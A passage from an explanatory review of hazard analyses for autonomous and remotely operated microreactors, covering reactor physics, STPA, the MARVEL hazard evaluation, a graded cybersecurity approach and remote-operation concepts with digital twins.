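# Hazard analyses of autonomous control for microreactors and advanced reactors

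## Small reactors, autonomous control and the search for hazards

A microreactor is a very small nuclear reactor, often designed to be built in a factory and shipped whole. Its likely customers are remote towns, military bases and other places that now depend on deliveries of fossil fuel. Many developers want to run microreactors with few or no operators on site, using remote control rooms, software that makes operating decisions by itself, or both. Engineers at US national laboratories and universities have been studying what could go wrong with this approach. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, have been working out how they would evaluate such analyses.

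There is no agreed size limit for microreactors. Belles and Muhlheim (2018) put the limit at 50 megawatts of electricity (MWe) in *Licensing Challenges Associated with Autonomous Control*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Ramuhalli and Cetiner (2019), also at Oak Ridge, gave a range of 1 to 20 MWe in *Concepts for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors*. In a news release, the NRC (2025) described microreactors as having about one percent or less of a large reactor's power. NRC staff wrote in a policy paper that they were not proposing a regulatory definition. A finding about "microreactors" may therefore concern a 1 MWe unit or a 50 MWe plant.

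These reactors are only now starting up. On 4 June 2026, a test reactor from the company Antares reached criticality, meaning a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, at Idaho National Laboratory. World Nuclear News' *Criticality for third US reactor ahead of 4 July deadline* (2026) reported that three microreactors under Department of Energy authorisation had reached criticality by the start of July, and *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (Patel, 2026) reported that a fourth advanced reactor did so within days. POWER Magazine's *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* includes a caution from the laboratory's director, John Wagner, that the Antares reactor sustained its reaction at essentially no measurable energy output. At that level, a reactor hardly warms up, so it does not test the link between heat and power that any controller,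 human or automated, has to manage.

### How power and temperature move

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases heat and two or three neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. Power is steady when k is 1, rises when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. Reactivity, defined as (k − 1)/k, is zero when power is steady and positive when it is rising. A little under 1 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear seconds or even minutes after the fission. This delay slows the reactor's response enough for motor-driven controls to keep up, provided k stays very close to 1.

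Large reactors mostly adjust k with control rods, which absorb neutrons when they move into the core. Many microreactor designs use control drums instead. *GURU* (2026), which includes a simulated microreactor controller, describes the usual arrangement, in which rotating drums surround the core. Each drum mostly reflects neutrons back inward but has one sector that absorbs them. Turning that sector toward the core lowers k, and turning it away raises k.

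In most designs, reactivity falls as the core gets hotter, partly because hot uranium-238 captures more neutrons (the Doppler effect). If a controller turns the drums outward by a few degrees, reactivity becomes positive, power climbs, and the core heats up until the lost reactivity brings k back to 1 at a higher temperature. Ramuhalli and Cetiner call many microreactor concepts "relatively self-controlling" for this reason. The same feedback applies to cooling. When more heat is drawn out, the core cools, gains reactivity and makes more power, so a command to a pump or a valve indirectly changes the reactor's power.

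Most large reactors use water to carry heat away from the core. Microreactor designers tend to aim for temperatures above 500°C, which rules out ordinary water, so they turn to helium gas or heat pipes. New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* describes the heat pipes in the Antares design as sealed steel tubes in which sodium boils at the hot end, condenses at a heat exchanger and returns to the core through a wick, without a pump.

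A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split nuclei are radioactive and control rods and drums cannot stop their decay. After a long run at steady power, this decay heat starts at roughly 6 or 7 percent of the earlier power, drops to about 1.5 percent within an hour, and falls below half a percent after a day. In a reactor of 10 megawatts thermal, that means some 650 kilowatts at first and 150 kilowatts an hour later, all of which must be removed. Ramuhalli and Cetiner's account of reactor safety therefore has two requirements, keeping k near 1 and removing heat without interruption.

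### Control, protection and passive safety

Two separate systems act on a reactor. The control system adjusts drums, pumps and valves to keep power and temperature at the desired levels. The protection system monitors a few measurements and shuts the reactor down when one of them approaches a safety limit, regardless of what the control system is doing.

Ramuhalli and Cetiner want to keep the control and protection systems separate in an autonomous plant as well. They would class the autonomous controller as a non-safety system, isolate it from the safety equipment, and bar it from interfering with any safety function. The plant would then not rely solely on complicated decision-making software to prevent a meltdown. But the protection system can only shut the reactor down, and it responds only to the conditions its designers chose to measure. A needless shutdown also does harm if the reactor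 is a town's only source of heat and light in winter.

Passive safety backs up both systems. It relies on physical effects and stored energy, with no outside power or command. Examples include negative temperature feedback and a spring that turns the drums to their absorbing side when the electricity fails. Antares claims, according to New Atlas, that its heat pipes would keep cooling the reactor after a complete loss of electricity. NRC's *Technical, Licensing, and Policy Considerations for Nth-of-a-Kind Microreactors* states that the agency's staff generally expect microreactors to have simple designs and enhanced safety characteristics.

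That expectation is about a class of reactors and needs to be checked for each design. Ramuhalli and Cetiner note that some concepts still include safety systems that need active control. They also think a heat-pipe reactor will probably need information on failed pipes and thermal strain to determine whether heat removal is adequate. Passive cooling works without commands, but an operator or the control system still has to monitor whether it is working.

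### Fewer people at the controls

The case for cutting staff is mostly economic. A small reactor lacks the economies of scale of a large one, and its crew does not shrink in proportion to its size. The staffing rules that Belles and Muhlheim reviewed in 2018 required the same minimum shift of licensed operators at a single microreactor as at a single large unit. Ramuhalli and Cetiner identify operation and maintenance as the main cost that an owner can control, and remote siting raises that cost. A microreactor at a remote site has to compete with diesel generators.

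They add two technical reasons. First, many microreactors will have to follow demand and switch between making electricity and supplying heat, and a handful of staff may struggle to make those decisions in time. Second, the designs are unfamiliar and can enter many different states, so Ramuhalli and Cetiner expect developers to prepare responses for the most likely scenarios and leave unlikely but serious ones to an autonomous system. That is an odd choice, because designers have the least experience with rare and serious events, and a controller can be wrong about them too.

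In 2025, NRC staff planned near-term guidance for reviewing remote and autonomous operation, and the agency later asked for comment on the subject in its proposed microreactor licensing rule, according to a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

Almost every reactor already has some automation, so "autonomous" needs a definition. Belles and Muhlheim defined automated control as a fixed response when a measured value reaches a set point, and autonomous control as independent action based on several inputs and trends. For example, a system that cuts power whenever the outlet temperature passes a given figure is automated, while one that detects a gradual rise in temperature, compares it with flow and demand, and selects one of several remedies is autonomous. The distinction is not sharp, and Belles and Muhlheim also call set-point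 control a basic form of autonomous control in which operators are expected to follow up. They noted that no operating nuclear power plant used high levels of autonomous control in 2018.

Engineers usually picture a continuum. Ramuhalli and Cetiner, who borrow theirs from the automation researcher Thomas Sheridan, give four examples for a microreactor:

- Fully manual operation, in which every sensor reading goes to an operator, who decides and acts.
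- Automated procedures. The controller makes limited decisions, and a person selects each change of operating mode, such as the move from startup to full power.
- Decisions by the control system alone, but only within a single operating mode. The protection system stays independent and overrides it at the trip limits.
- Risk-informed decision-making, in which the controller also handles some changes of mode, weighing the probability and consequences of its options and, at best, predicting demand and the plant's condition.

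Greater autonomy saves labour, but Ramuhalli and Cetiner warn that it also increases the likelihood and potential consequences of machine error and can reduce the chance for a person to step in. They treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, to be weighed against staffing, complexity and reliability. Oak Ridge's Transformational Challenge Reactor project chose a modest target in which algorithms would handle startup from hot standby and changes in power, using explicit rules whose logical properties engineers could prove.

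Remote operation differs from autonomous operation because it concerns where the people are. A conventional plant is neither remote nor autonomous, since its operators work on site and its routine control follows set points. If the crew moved to another city and used the same controls over a data link, the plant would be remote but not autonomous. Belles and Muhlheim thought that rule changes could allow this for small, passively safe reactors. A laboratory reactor whose control system decides when to change power while staff watch from the next room is autonomous but not remote. A space reactor observed from Earth is both, as is a microreactor that runs itself at an unstaffed site while a distant centre monitors it and can send a technician.

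Controllers also differ in how they choose an action. Some follow written rules. Others, like the one in *GURU*, use a simplified physical model to predict the effect of each possible command. A learned controller learns its behaviour, or its model of the plant, from data. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) traces learned reactor control back to at least the 1990s and lists recent studies that apply reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to microreactors. One kind of controller may have a weakness that another lacks, so it matters which kind an analyst considered and whether it was working software or only a concept.

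### Looking for hazards

*Hazard Analysis* (Rebstock, 2022), a report from the NRC's research office, first defines a hazard broadly as anything that can go wrong, such as an automated bakery putting too many chocolate chips in the cookies. For practical work, it uses a stricter definition from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), which sets out the method used in much of the later work on reactor control. The handbook defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. A loss is death, injury, damage, pollution, or any other harm that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable.

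They use a nuclear plant to show the difference between a loss and a hazard. Deaths in a nearby city would be a loss, but they depend partly on the wind and the city's location, which the plant's engineers don't control. The engineers can control the release of radioactive material, so that release is the hazard. A broken sensor is only a possible cause in this vocabulary, not a hazard or a loss.

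System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) has four steps. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next they draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what can command each part of the system and what feedback comes back. They then ask when each command would create a hazard, which gives them a list of unsafe control actions. Last, they work out how each unsafe action could come about and how a safe command might be sent but never take effect.

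A command can be unsafe in four ways. Take a controller that can order a microreactor's drums inward to lower the power:

| Kind of unsafe control action | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | Cooling weakens and no order goes to the drums |
| The command is given when it should not be | The drums turn inward while a base in midwinter has no other source of power |
| The timing or order is wrong | The drums turn inward only after the core has overheated |
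| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The drums stop turning before power has fallen to what the cooling can carry |

Every row contains the same command, and only the circumstances make it unsafe, so Leveson and Thomas insist that each entry state its context. They also tell analysts to keep an entry even when a safeguard should catch it, because the safeguard may fail or may not suit the situation. An unsafe control action for a reactor therefore stays on the list despite the protection system and passive safety. Because STPA keeps these entries, works from the worst case and assigns no probabilities, a long list does not mean that the reactor is dangerous.

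Older hazard analysis methods look for component failures. Failure modes and effects analysis takes each component in turn and examines what would happen if it failed. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, often with a probability for each. Both methods work well for pumps and relays, but much less well when every part performs as designed and an accident still happens. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced a false signal as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The legs had behaved as expected, but the software's requirements did not account for that behaviour.

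Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison made, STPA has found everything the traditional methods found, and more, at lower cost. They are promoting their own method, so their claim should be treated with some caution. They also call the four kinds of unsafe control action provably complete. That may well be true of the categories, but an analyst can fill in all four columns and still miss the circumstances that matter. Rebstock describes hazard analysis as a qualitative way of generating questions, with no guarantee that the questions are complete or the answers correct. He nonetheless thinks it may be the only available way to get adequate assurance for digital systems of any real complexity.

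*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes 11 sessions in which NRC employees tried the method. The organisers gave the 59 participants descriptions of real instrumentation and control designs, including two systems from the nuclear industry, but did not tell them what had later gone wrong. Working in groups of two to eight, the participants found real flaws that the original designers and reviewers had missed. Groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

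This is decent evidence that regulators can learn STPA and use it to find real problems, but weaker evidence that STPA beats the alternatives. The organisers picked designs whose flaws conventional reviews had already missed, so the comparison could not favour the older methods, and the lead author had co-written the handbook. The NRC participants were wary of applications that argue a system without diverse backups is safe because STPA has found every significant hazard. They said the agency had no experience with such applications, no guidance for reviewing them, and no criteria for judging the analysts' competence.

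A diagram of the control structure of a microreactor with nobody on site raises four questions. Who can command the reactor, and from where? How does the controller choose among the available actions? What can it sense, and how would anyone know that a measurement was wrong? Who takes over when the controller cannot handle a situation?

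## How hazard analyses of microreactors treat the control system

Engineers at two US national laboratories have addressed parts of these questions for particular designs. Those at Idaho National Laboratory analysed a small test reactor called MARVEL, and those at Sandia National Laboratories analysed a hypothetical reactor cooled by heat pipes. Together they produced a conventional hazard evaluation, an STPA of a single command, and a cybersecurity analysis.

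None of the controllers in these documents was learned from data. MARVEL's control drums move when an operator commands it, its protection system shuts the reactor down at fixed set points, and Sandia's control system is only a concept. Each team's conclusion about how much harm a faulty controller could do depended a good deal on what the team counted as harm.

### MARVEL

MARVEL (Microreactor Applications Research, Validation and Evaluation) is tiny even for a microreactor. *MARVEL Hazard Evaluation* (Patterson, 2023) gives its full power as 85 kilowatts of heat, less than a hundredth of the output of a 10-megawatt unit. The fuel heats a liquid sodium-potassium alloy, which rises when hot and sinks as it cools, so the coolant circulates without pumps. A second liquid metal carries the heat to four Stirling engines. In each engine, a sealed gas expands at a hot end and contracts at a cold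 end, which drives a piston that generates electricity.

Four control drums surround the core, and turning them inward lowers the power. An absorber rod above the centre of the core falls in by gravity when the reactor trips (shuts down in an emergency). Staff clear the building before the reactor starts, and the control room is 770 metres away.

The designers also want MARVEL to serve as a test bed for advanced control. *Security-Inclusive Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Eggers, O'Rear and colleagues, 2024) lists autonomous control, remote operation and digital twins among the technologies researchers should be able to try on the reactor. But the reactor in the hazard documents is more conventional. Operators enter a request on a screen, the control system moves a drum, and interlocks allow only one drum or the central rod to move at a time (Eggers, Sinha Roy and colleagues, 2025, *FY25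 Security Inclusive Model-Based Systems Engineering Project*).

*MARVEL Safety Analysis Strategy and Main Results* (Gerstner, April 2026) still described MARVEL as intended for installation in Idaho's Transient Reactor Test facility. Both hazard documents used the "90 percent" design of 2023, in which the engines sat on top of the reactor, but in 2025 the project team designed an intermediate cooling loop and moved the engines out of the reactor pit. *MARVEL Reactor Digital Engineering Developments* (2026) lists digital-twin simulation among the project's design tools, which is very different from using a digital twin to help run the reactor.

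### From a misplaced drum to a radiation dose

Patterson's evaluation supports the safety case that the Department of Energy requires before MARVEL can run. The analysts first identified initiating events, the faults that could start an accident, using NRC guidance, the safety documents of other reactors, and a failure modes and effects analysis of MARVEL's own systems. The other reactors included KRUSTY, a small space-reactor experiment that also used Stirling engines.

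Events inside the plant fall into ten categories, including planned and unplanned shutdowns, loss of electricity, too much or too little heat removal, reduced coolant flow, leaks, and unwanted changes in reactivity. One category, an increase in the amount of coolant, does not apply to MARVEL. The external events are mostly earthquakes, fires, floods, and dropped crane loads.

The analysts then put each event in a frequency band, using judgement and other reactors' records. An anticipated event is expected to happen more than once in 100 years, an unlikely event between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, and an extremely unlikely event between once in 10,000 and once in a million years. Anything rarer is "beyond extremely unlikely".

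They ranked consequences mainly by radiation dose. For a member of the public at the laboratory's boundary, a dose below 5 rem is low and one above 25 rem is high. (An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.) For workers elsewhere on the site, the corresponding thresholds are 25 and 100 rem.

The faults that bear most directly on control are these:

| Fault | Frequency band | Main safeguards |
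|---|---|---|
| Drums turn inward without an order | Anticipated | The reactor shuts down; decay heat still has to leave |
| One drum is in the wrong position | Anticipated | The fuel tolerates it even if the reactor fails to trip |
| A drum or the central rod moves because of an electronic or physical fault | Unlikely | Hard stops on the drums, the trip system, temperature feedback |
| Several drums are out of position | Extremely unlikely | Relays that prevent more than one drum from running outward |
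| All four drums are out of position | Beyond extremely unlikely | The same relays |
| One engine stops, for example through a fault in its control unit | Anticipated | The three other engines |
| Several engines stop | Unlikely | Passive heat removal through the structure |

Most of the protection against a wrong drum command is hardware outside the control software. The analysts assumed that a runaway motor would turn its drum as fast as the motor physically can. They relied on hard stops that limit the drum's travel enough to keep the fuel within its temperature limits even if all the available reactivity were added at once. If the reactor trips, any one of the four drums can shut it down from full power with the other three at their outer stops and the central rod fully withdrawn.

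The results in this table depend heavily on the relays. Low frequencies for several misplaced drums make sense if the drums fail independently, but they may not if one control system can command all four. A software error could send the same wrong order to each drum in turn, and the relays and stops would have to limit the effects. Patterson attributes spurious drum movement to failed electronics, heat, radiation, physical damage and earthquakes, and also allows for operator error. Patterson does not list as a cause a controller that works exactly as its programmers intended but still gives the wrong order.

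From each initiating event, the analysts followed an event tree, a diagram that branches each time a safeguard works or fails. In the first branch, the protection system turns the drums inward. If that fails, temperature feedback may hold the power down, and if feedback fails too, operators may shut the reactor down by hand. Each of these three routes then splits into four outcomes: the engines carry the heat away, the passive path does, both fail but the coolant boundary holds, or the boundary fails too. A final branch, in which nothing controls the reactivity, brings the total to 13 sequences.

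Each extra failure lowers the frequency of a sequence by one band if the failed system is active and by two if it is passive. A drum ending up in the wrong position is an anticipated event. If the engines then fail to remove heat, the sequence becomes unlikely. If the passive path fails as well, Patterson calls the sequence extremely unlikely, although a strict reading of the rule would put it one band lower. Losing the fuel, its cladding and the coolant boundary together is beyond extremely unlikely.

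In that worst case, the evaluation assumes a dose of 2.65 rem to a member of the public 6 kilometres away and 27.5 rem to someone at the control room. On the laboratory's scales, the public dose is low and the control-room dose is moderate. Patterson finds the risk acceptable for both groups and concludes that MARVEL can operate safely with the listed safety equipment in place.

These ratings are less certain than they look in a table. Patterson stresses that the evaluation is not a probabilistic risk assessment, and that the uncertainty is large because reliability data for microreactors are so scarce. The analysts tried to compensate by favoring the cautious end of each range. Because the design was unfinished, they also had to make assumptions about it, such as that its systems would fail safe if power was lost.

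The MARVEL evaluation uses an operating rule to cover a gap in the analysis. The reactor has four electric heaters, with a combined power of about 14 kilowatts, that can warm the coolant before the chain reaction starts. Engineers had simulated a normal startup with the heaters but not an accident in which they came on at the wrong time, so the evaluation requires that they stay disabled after startup. Under autonomous control, designers would have to build that rule into the software or, preferably, into a switch that the software cannot override.

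Gerstner likewise describes the safety analysis as qualitative and suggests that other developers may want to follow the same strategy. They would be wise to adopt the method but not the doses, which depend on MARVEL's very small core and isolated site.

### The command to stop an engine

In their 2025 report, Eggers and colleagues examined how a single command, "Engine STOP", could go wrong. They were testing whether STPA could become part of model-based systems engineering, in which engineers keep a design's requirements, diagrams and simulations in linked computer models. They eventually want to change the design in the model and check which unsafe control actions disappear.

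Even this simple command can come from several places. An operator can send it from a control room screen, through the network and an industrial computer that serves all four engines. The reactor's control system can send it after a trip. Each engine also has its own control unit, which sends the command when it measures too little cooling water. A local panel on each engine has a stop button. The control unit receives feedback on water flow, temperature and the state of the engine.

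The team was concerned with three outcomes: damage to an engine, an unwanted reactor trip, and damage to the reactor from sudden cooling. They found six unsafe control actions. In two, the command is missing. In one, it comes when nobody needs it. One is too early and two are too late. Three of the actual entries, in plain words, are:

- No stop command goes out when the flow of cooling water drops below 20 litres a minute. The engine keeps running without enough cooling and may be damaged.
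- The command goes out while the reactor is at power. The engine no longer removes heat, the temperature rises, and the reactor has to trip.
- No command goes out after the reactor has shut down. The engines keep drawing heat from a core that now produces very little, and the metal around the coolant cools too quickly.

The last of these is the worst because rapid cooling can crack or deform the coolant boundary. Eggers and colleagues list a possible release of radioactive material among its effects. This case also shows that a shutdown does not necessarily end the danger. The protection system has turned the drums inward and stopped the chain reaction, but a small controller on a piece of generating equipment is now damaging the reactor.

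Two years before the STPA, Patterson's evaluation had already noted that engines running on after a trip could strain the coolant boundary. It relied on an automatic engine stop followed by a slow, controlled cooldown, but for a planned shutdown it classified that stop as not safety-related. The STPA added a detailed account of how the stop could fail. Overcooling and the poor reliability of engines on top of the reactor were the two reasons for the 2025 redesign with the intermediate loop.

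Eggers and colleagues left out the fourth kind of unsafe control action, a command that lasts too long or ends too soon. Leaving it out is reasonable for a stop signal, which either arrives or doesn't, but would be a serious gap in an analysis of a control drum, which may keep turning for as long as the command lasts.

The team worked out possible causes for three of the six unsafe actions. They found 16 for an engine running without cooling water, 14 for an engine running on after shutdown, and 15 for an engine stopping at full power. Of these 45 causes, 24 involve feedback, such as a wrong flow reading or a report that a running engine is off. Nine lie in the control unit, six involve commands that are lost or altered on the way, and six involve engines that receive conflicting orders or do not respond properly.

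The 9 scenarios in the control unit repeat the same three causes for each unsafe action: a design flaw, a wrong configuration, and a worn or failed part. That is enough detail for a device this simple. In the team's computer model, the unit runs the cooling pumps with a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard formula that adjusts a motor according to the present error, the accumulated past error, and how fast the error is changing. An engineer can read and test this formula. With a learned controller, "design flaw" would have to cover everything that might be wrong with its training data, its objective and its behaviour in new conditions, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from one line in a table.

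The team proposed several remedies for each problem. For low water flow, they suggested an extra analogue switch wired straight to the engine, so that the engine could stop without the control unit. They noted that the switch could also fail and that somebody would have to set it correctly. For overcooling, they suggested a separate manual stop circuit, which depends on an operator following the procedure.

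They had not yet tested these remedies. Their model also treats the reactor only as a heat source, so it cannot show how the core would respond to an engine that stops or fails to stop. They left MARVEL's drums and its main control system for later work.

By April 2026, according to the progress update *Semi-Automation of Model-Based Engineering for Cybersecurity by Design* (Eggers, Sinha Roy and colleagues, 2026), the team was also connecting its model to RELAP5-3D, a program that simulates how heat and coolant move through a reactor. The update lists a large language model as an aid to the STPA. The language model helps the analysts and has no part in controlling MARVEL.

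### Assuming that the controller does its worst

In *An Efficient Graded Approach for the Design of Secure Instrumentation and Control*, Maccarone, James and colleagues (2023) assumed that an adversary already controlled every digital system in the plant and could give any command the equipment was physically able to carry out. They then asked whether the plant's design would still prevent an unacceptable outcome.

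The assumption comes from work on cybersecurity, but it is also useful for other faults. If the physical design can withstand any command, it doesn't matter whether a bad command came from an intruder, a programming error or a badly trained model.

The method has three tiers. In Tier 1, analysts look for physical features that eliminate the consequence. Features that only delay it help, but they are not enough for a scenario to pass. Scenarios that fail go to Tier 2, where analysts look for ways to keep outsiders from reaching the systems involved. Any scenarios that remain go to Tier 3, where analysts add active defences. Maccarone and colleagues applied shortened versions of Tiers 1 and 2 and left out Tier 3 because it needs a more detailed design than they had.

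Their reactor was hypothetical. They took its main systems from public documents about Westinghouse's eVinci, a heat-pipe microreactor, and used engineering judgement for the site layout and the control network. The findings therefore apply to the hypothetical reactor and are not an assessment of eVinci.

The hazard analysis used the first three steps of STPA to identify what could go wrong. The losses it considered were a release of radioactive material, lost power generation and a damaged reputation. The hazards for reactivity control were too much reactivity, too little reactivity and an unintended trip. The threshold for too much reactivity was one dollar, the point at which the chain reaction can grow without delayed neutrons.

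The paper then works through three failures of the drum system:

- The plant loses the ability to reduce reactivity when there is too much. Power rises until a separate emergency system trips the reactor.
- It loses the ability to add reactivity when there is too little. Output falls, and repeated swings in power could wear out the heat pipes or other equipment.
- The controller loses the true position of a drum. It leaves the drum where it adds reactivity, and the emergency system again has to step in.

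None of the three passed Tier 1. The team suggested slower motors, physical limits on drum position for each operating mode, separate motors for the two directions, and several independent position sensors. They judged that these changes would provide more time but not remove the potential for harm, and noted that separate motors would complicate the system.

The paper also shows how easily a drum command can be misunderstood. In Sandia's reactor, turning a drum inward adds reactivity, whereas in MARVEL it removes reactivity. But the text of the first scenario describes a drum that fails to turn inward when reactivity is already too high, which would be the safe outcome under the paper's own convention. The table of unsafe control actions has the directions right, so the intended meaning is clear enough, but the same confusion in a controller's requirements would be much more serious.

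Failing Tier 1 does not prove that the core would be damaged. Maccarone and colleagues did not calculate how high the power would go or how far temperature feedback would limit it, and they expected the emergency system to trip the reactor in two of the three cases. They treat an unwanted trip as a bad result in their list of losses. MARVEL's drum stops might well have satisfied them on fuel damage, since the stops are meant to keep the fuel within its limits whatever the drum motor does.

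The Tier 2 redesign divided the control network into zones according to the plant's functions. Emergency shutdown, decay heat removal and containment went into the most isolated zone. Normal control of reactivity and heat came next, followed by power generation, with office systems and the internet in the outermost zone. Ramuhalli and Cetiner want much the same separation of control from protection in an autonomous plant.

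Their method also exposes a weakness in frequency ratings. One of its questions is whether an adversary could cause accident conditions that safety analysts had considered unlikely. Patterson's bands are reasonable for parts that wear out or break at random, but they are little help in rating faults with a common cause, whether that cause is deliberate or a software mistake. Unlike a random relay failure, a software error recurs every time the conditions that trigger it do, which could be once a century or every cold morning.

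### An illustration: "turn the drum outward"

Neither Idaho's 2025 STPA nor Sandia's paper applies all four kinds of unsafe control action to a drum command. The table below does so as an illustration, with invented entries for a hypothetical autonomous controller running a reactor like MARVEL, in which turning a drum outward raises the power.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Circumstances | What might limit the harm |
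|---|---|---|
| The command is missing | A town needs more heat on a cold night, and the drums stay where they are | Feedback adds some power as the core cools, but the heat arrives at a lower temperature |
| The command is given when it should not be | Two of the four engines have stopped, and the controller raises the power anyway | Drum stops, temperature feedback, a trip on high temperature |
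| The timing or order is wrong | A second drum starts to turn outward before the first has stopped | Relays that allow only one drum to move outward |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | A drum turns past the requested position, or halts early and leaves the core heated unevenly | A drum stop for the overrun; for uneven heating, only a sensor in the right place |

The safeguards are strongest for commands that would produce too much power and weakest for the case in the first row, because a protection system cannot supply missing heat.

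### Does passive safety make the controller harmless?

A developer could use MARVEL to argue that faults in the controller hardly matter. In this argument, hardware limits what any command can do, and if the hardware fails, the rising temperature reduces the power. Decay heat then escapes through the structure without electricity or commands. If all of that fails, the core is too small to do the public much harm. The developer would conclude that almost any controller, including a learned one, could run the reactor and cause nothing worse than an inconvenience.

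The argument looks sound on the specific question of whether a bad drum command could melt MARVEL's core. MARVEL's stops and relays limit what software can do. Its fuel also has strong negative feedback, which TRIGA research reactors with the same type of fuel have demonstrated. Patterson reports that the predicted peak fuel temperature in the most extreme accident is nearly 300°C below the recommended limit.

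The claim is weaker when applied to microreactors in general, and each step needs its own evidence. For example, no one can rely on limits on the control drums until those limits exist. The public description of Sandia's reactor specified none, so the analysts had to propose some.

In MARVEL, the fuel's temperature feedback is negative, but the coolant and the beryllium parts around the core have a smaller positive effect, which arrives later as they heat up. Patterson calculates that the negative effect easily outweighs the positive one, though operators still have to allow for the delayed positive effect.

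Feedback only lowers the power to match the rate at which heat leaves, and does not finish the shutdown. To stop the chain reaction, Patterson writes, "operators must manually initiate the insertion" of the drums. A fully unattended reactor would need some other way to stop it.

Passive heat removal also has limits. MARVEL's passive path can remove decay heat but not the heat produced at full power, and a flooded pit, debris or damaged shielding could block it. Just after shutdown, MARVEL produces around 5 or 6 kilowatts of decay heat, while the 10-megawatt reactor in the earlier example produces about 650 kilowatts. A designer may be able to remove that much heat passively, but MARVEL's success would not show that this is possible.

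The same goes for the claim that a small core can't do much harm. MARVEL's low public dose is for a person 6 kilometres away. A microreactor that heats a town would have much closer neighbours, and probably a much larger core. Even for MARVEL, the assumed worst-case dose at 770 metres is 27.5 rem, which the laboratory rates as moderate on the scale for workers but which would be high on the scale for the public. Patterson considers the sequence that leads to this dose extremely improbable, but its probability depends on the reliability of the safeguards, not on the size of the core.

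Patterson recognizes that it would be circular to assume that inherent safety features never fail and then conclude that no accident can happen. The evaluation therefore includes a branch on which even temperature feedback fails.

The argument is also limited to harm from radiation and toxic chemicals, the only consequences on Patterson's scale, so it leaves out harms such as a town losing heat. Eggers and colleagues note that an owner might consider an unnecessary reactor trip a serious event, and Sandia's team treated lost generation as a harm from the start.

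Damage to equipment is a bigger problem for the argument, because the equipment may be part of what makes the reactor safe. The coolant boundary, for example, is one of the barriers that keep radioactive material in. If the engines keep running after a trip and crack it, a fault in an ordinary controller will have weakened a passive safeguard. The power swings that concerned Sandia's team could also damage heat pipes, which cool a heat-pipe reactor and are a large part of its safety case. A controller could cause such damage over months without the reactor ever reaching a trip limit.

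That leaves faults that the analysts never considered, or considered and set aside. The startup heaters are a small example, and a shared software error that affects several drums is a more worrying one. Supporters of passive safety could reasonably suggest adding more hardware limits, and Idaho's engineers did roughly that when they moved MARVEL's engines behind an intermediate loop. But they did it partly because someone had already worked out that an engine left running could damage the reactor. Physical protection covers the bad commands that designers have thought of, and perhaps some others by luck, so it does not replace an analysis of the controller.

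## Remote commands and the loss of operator authority

The engineers at Idaho and Sandia mostly examined what a command could do once it reached the equipment. A remote operator also depends on a communication link to deliver the command, and has to judge the plant's condition from whatever data the link returns.

Operator authority is the practical ability to see the plant's state, command it and override its controller. Suppose that an operator 300 kilometres away wants to raise a town's reactor from 60 to 80 percent power. The operator can lose authority in four ways:

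- The link fails. The command never arrives, and the operator can no longer see what the reactor is doing.
- The display is wrong. The screen shows healthy cooling, so the operator asks for 80 percent, but the cooling has weakened.
- The system refuses a sound command. The town needs the heat and the reactor could supply it, but a safeguard blocks the order.
- The reactor accepts a harmful command. The sender may be an operator who has made a mistake, or an intruder.

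An operator will notice a lost connection almost at once, but may trust an incorrect display for much longer because nothing about it prompts a check.

*Digital Twin Verification for Advanced Reactor Remote Operations* (Ulrich, Oncken and colleagues, 2023) assumes that communication links will fail. A private network to every remote reactor would cost too much, so operators will probably have to use networks that their company does not control and cannot fully trust.

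Delays and dropouts in the communication link limit what a remote operator should be able to command. Turning a control drum by a few degrees and watching the response requires quick feedback, and the reactor keeps responding if the link drops halfway. Ulrich and colleagues would let operators send only system-level commands, such as a new power level, and leave the drum movements to the on-site control system. A system-level command also has a definite goal, which makes it easier to check than the movement of a single valve.

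Stevens, Oncken and colleagues (2023) write in *Opportunities and Challenges for Remote Microreactor Operations* that a delay of a few seconds would hardly matter for such commands. An emergency shutdown command is more urgent, and they suggest that normal control, safety and monitoring may each need a separate channel. They also ask whether a remote centre needs an emergency shutdown command at all, since passive features should prevent a meltdown. Some reactors may need one. In one case in Patterson's evaluation of MARVEL, operators have to order the drums inward themselves. With nobody on site, that order would have to come from the remote centre or another automatic system.

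Operators can also lose authority when all the equipment works. Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, warn that an operator in charge of several reactors may confuse one with another. If a site keeps its own control room as well, the two crews need a reliable way to establish which has control. If a colour means different things on the two sets of screens, the crew taking over could misunderstand the plant's condition. The researchers, from the NRC and Idaho, draw these concerns from hypothetical arrangements and from other industries, since there is no experience of running a power reactor this way.

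### Two digital twins and a certifier

*Risk Analysis for Remote Operation of Microreactors* (Culler, Oncken and colleagues, 2024) studies a conceptual system meant to detect wrong data and harmful commands in reactors of roughly 20 megawatts or less. The system depends on digital twins, which are computer models updated with live data from the plant. The paper leaves open whether the twins would use physical equations or models learned from data.

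A command would pass through these steps:

1. The operator enters it on a screen at the remote centre.
2. A digital twin at the centre takes the latest known state of the reactor and predicts what the command would do. A second twin, at the reactor, makes its own prediction.
3. A server at the reactor, the certifier, receives both results. It forwards the command to the reactor's control system only if both twins predict a safe outcome for the equipment and the grid.

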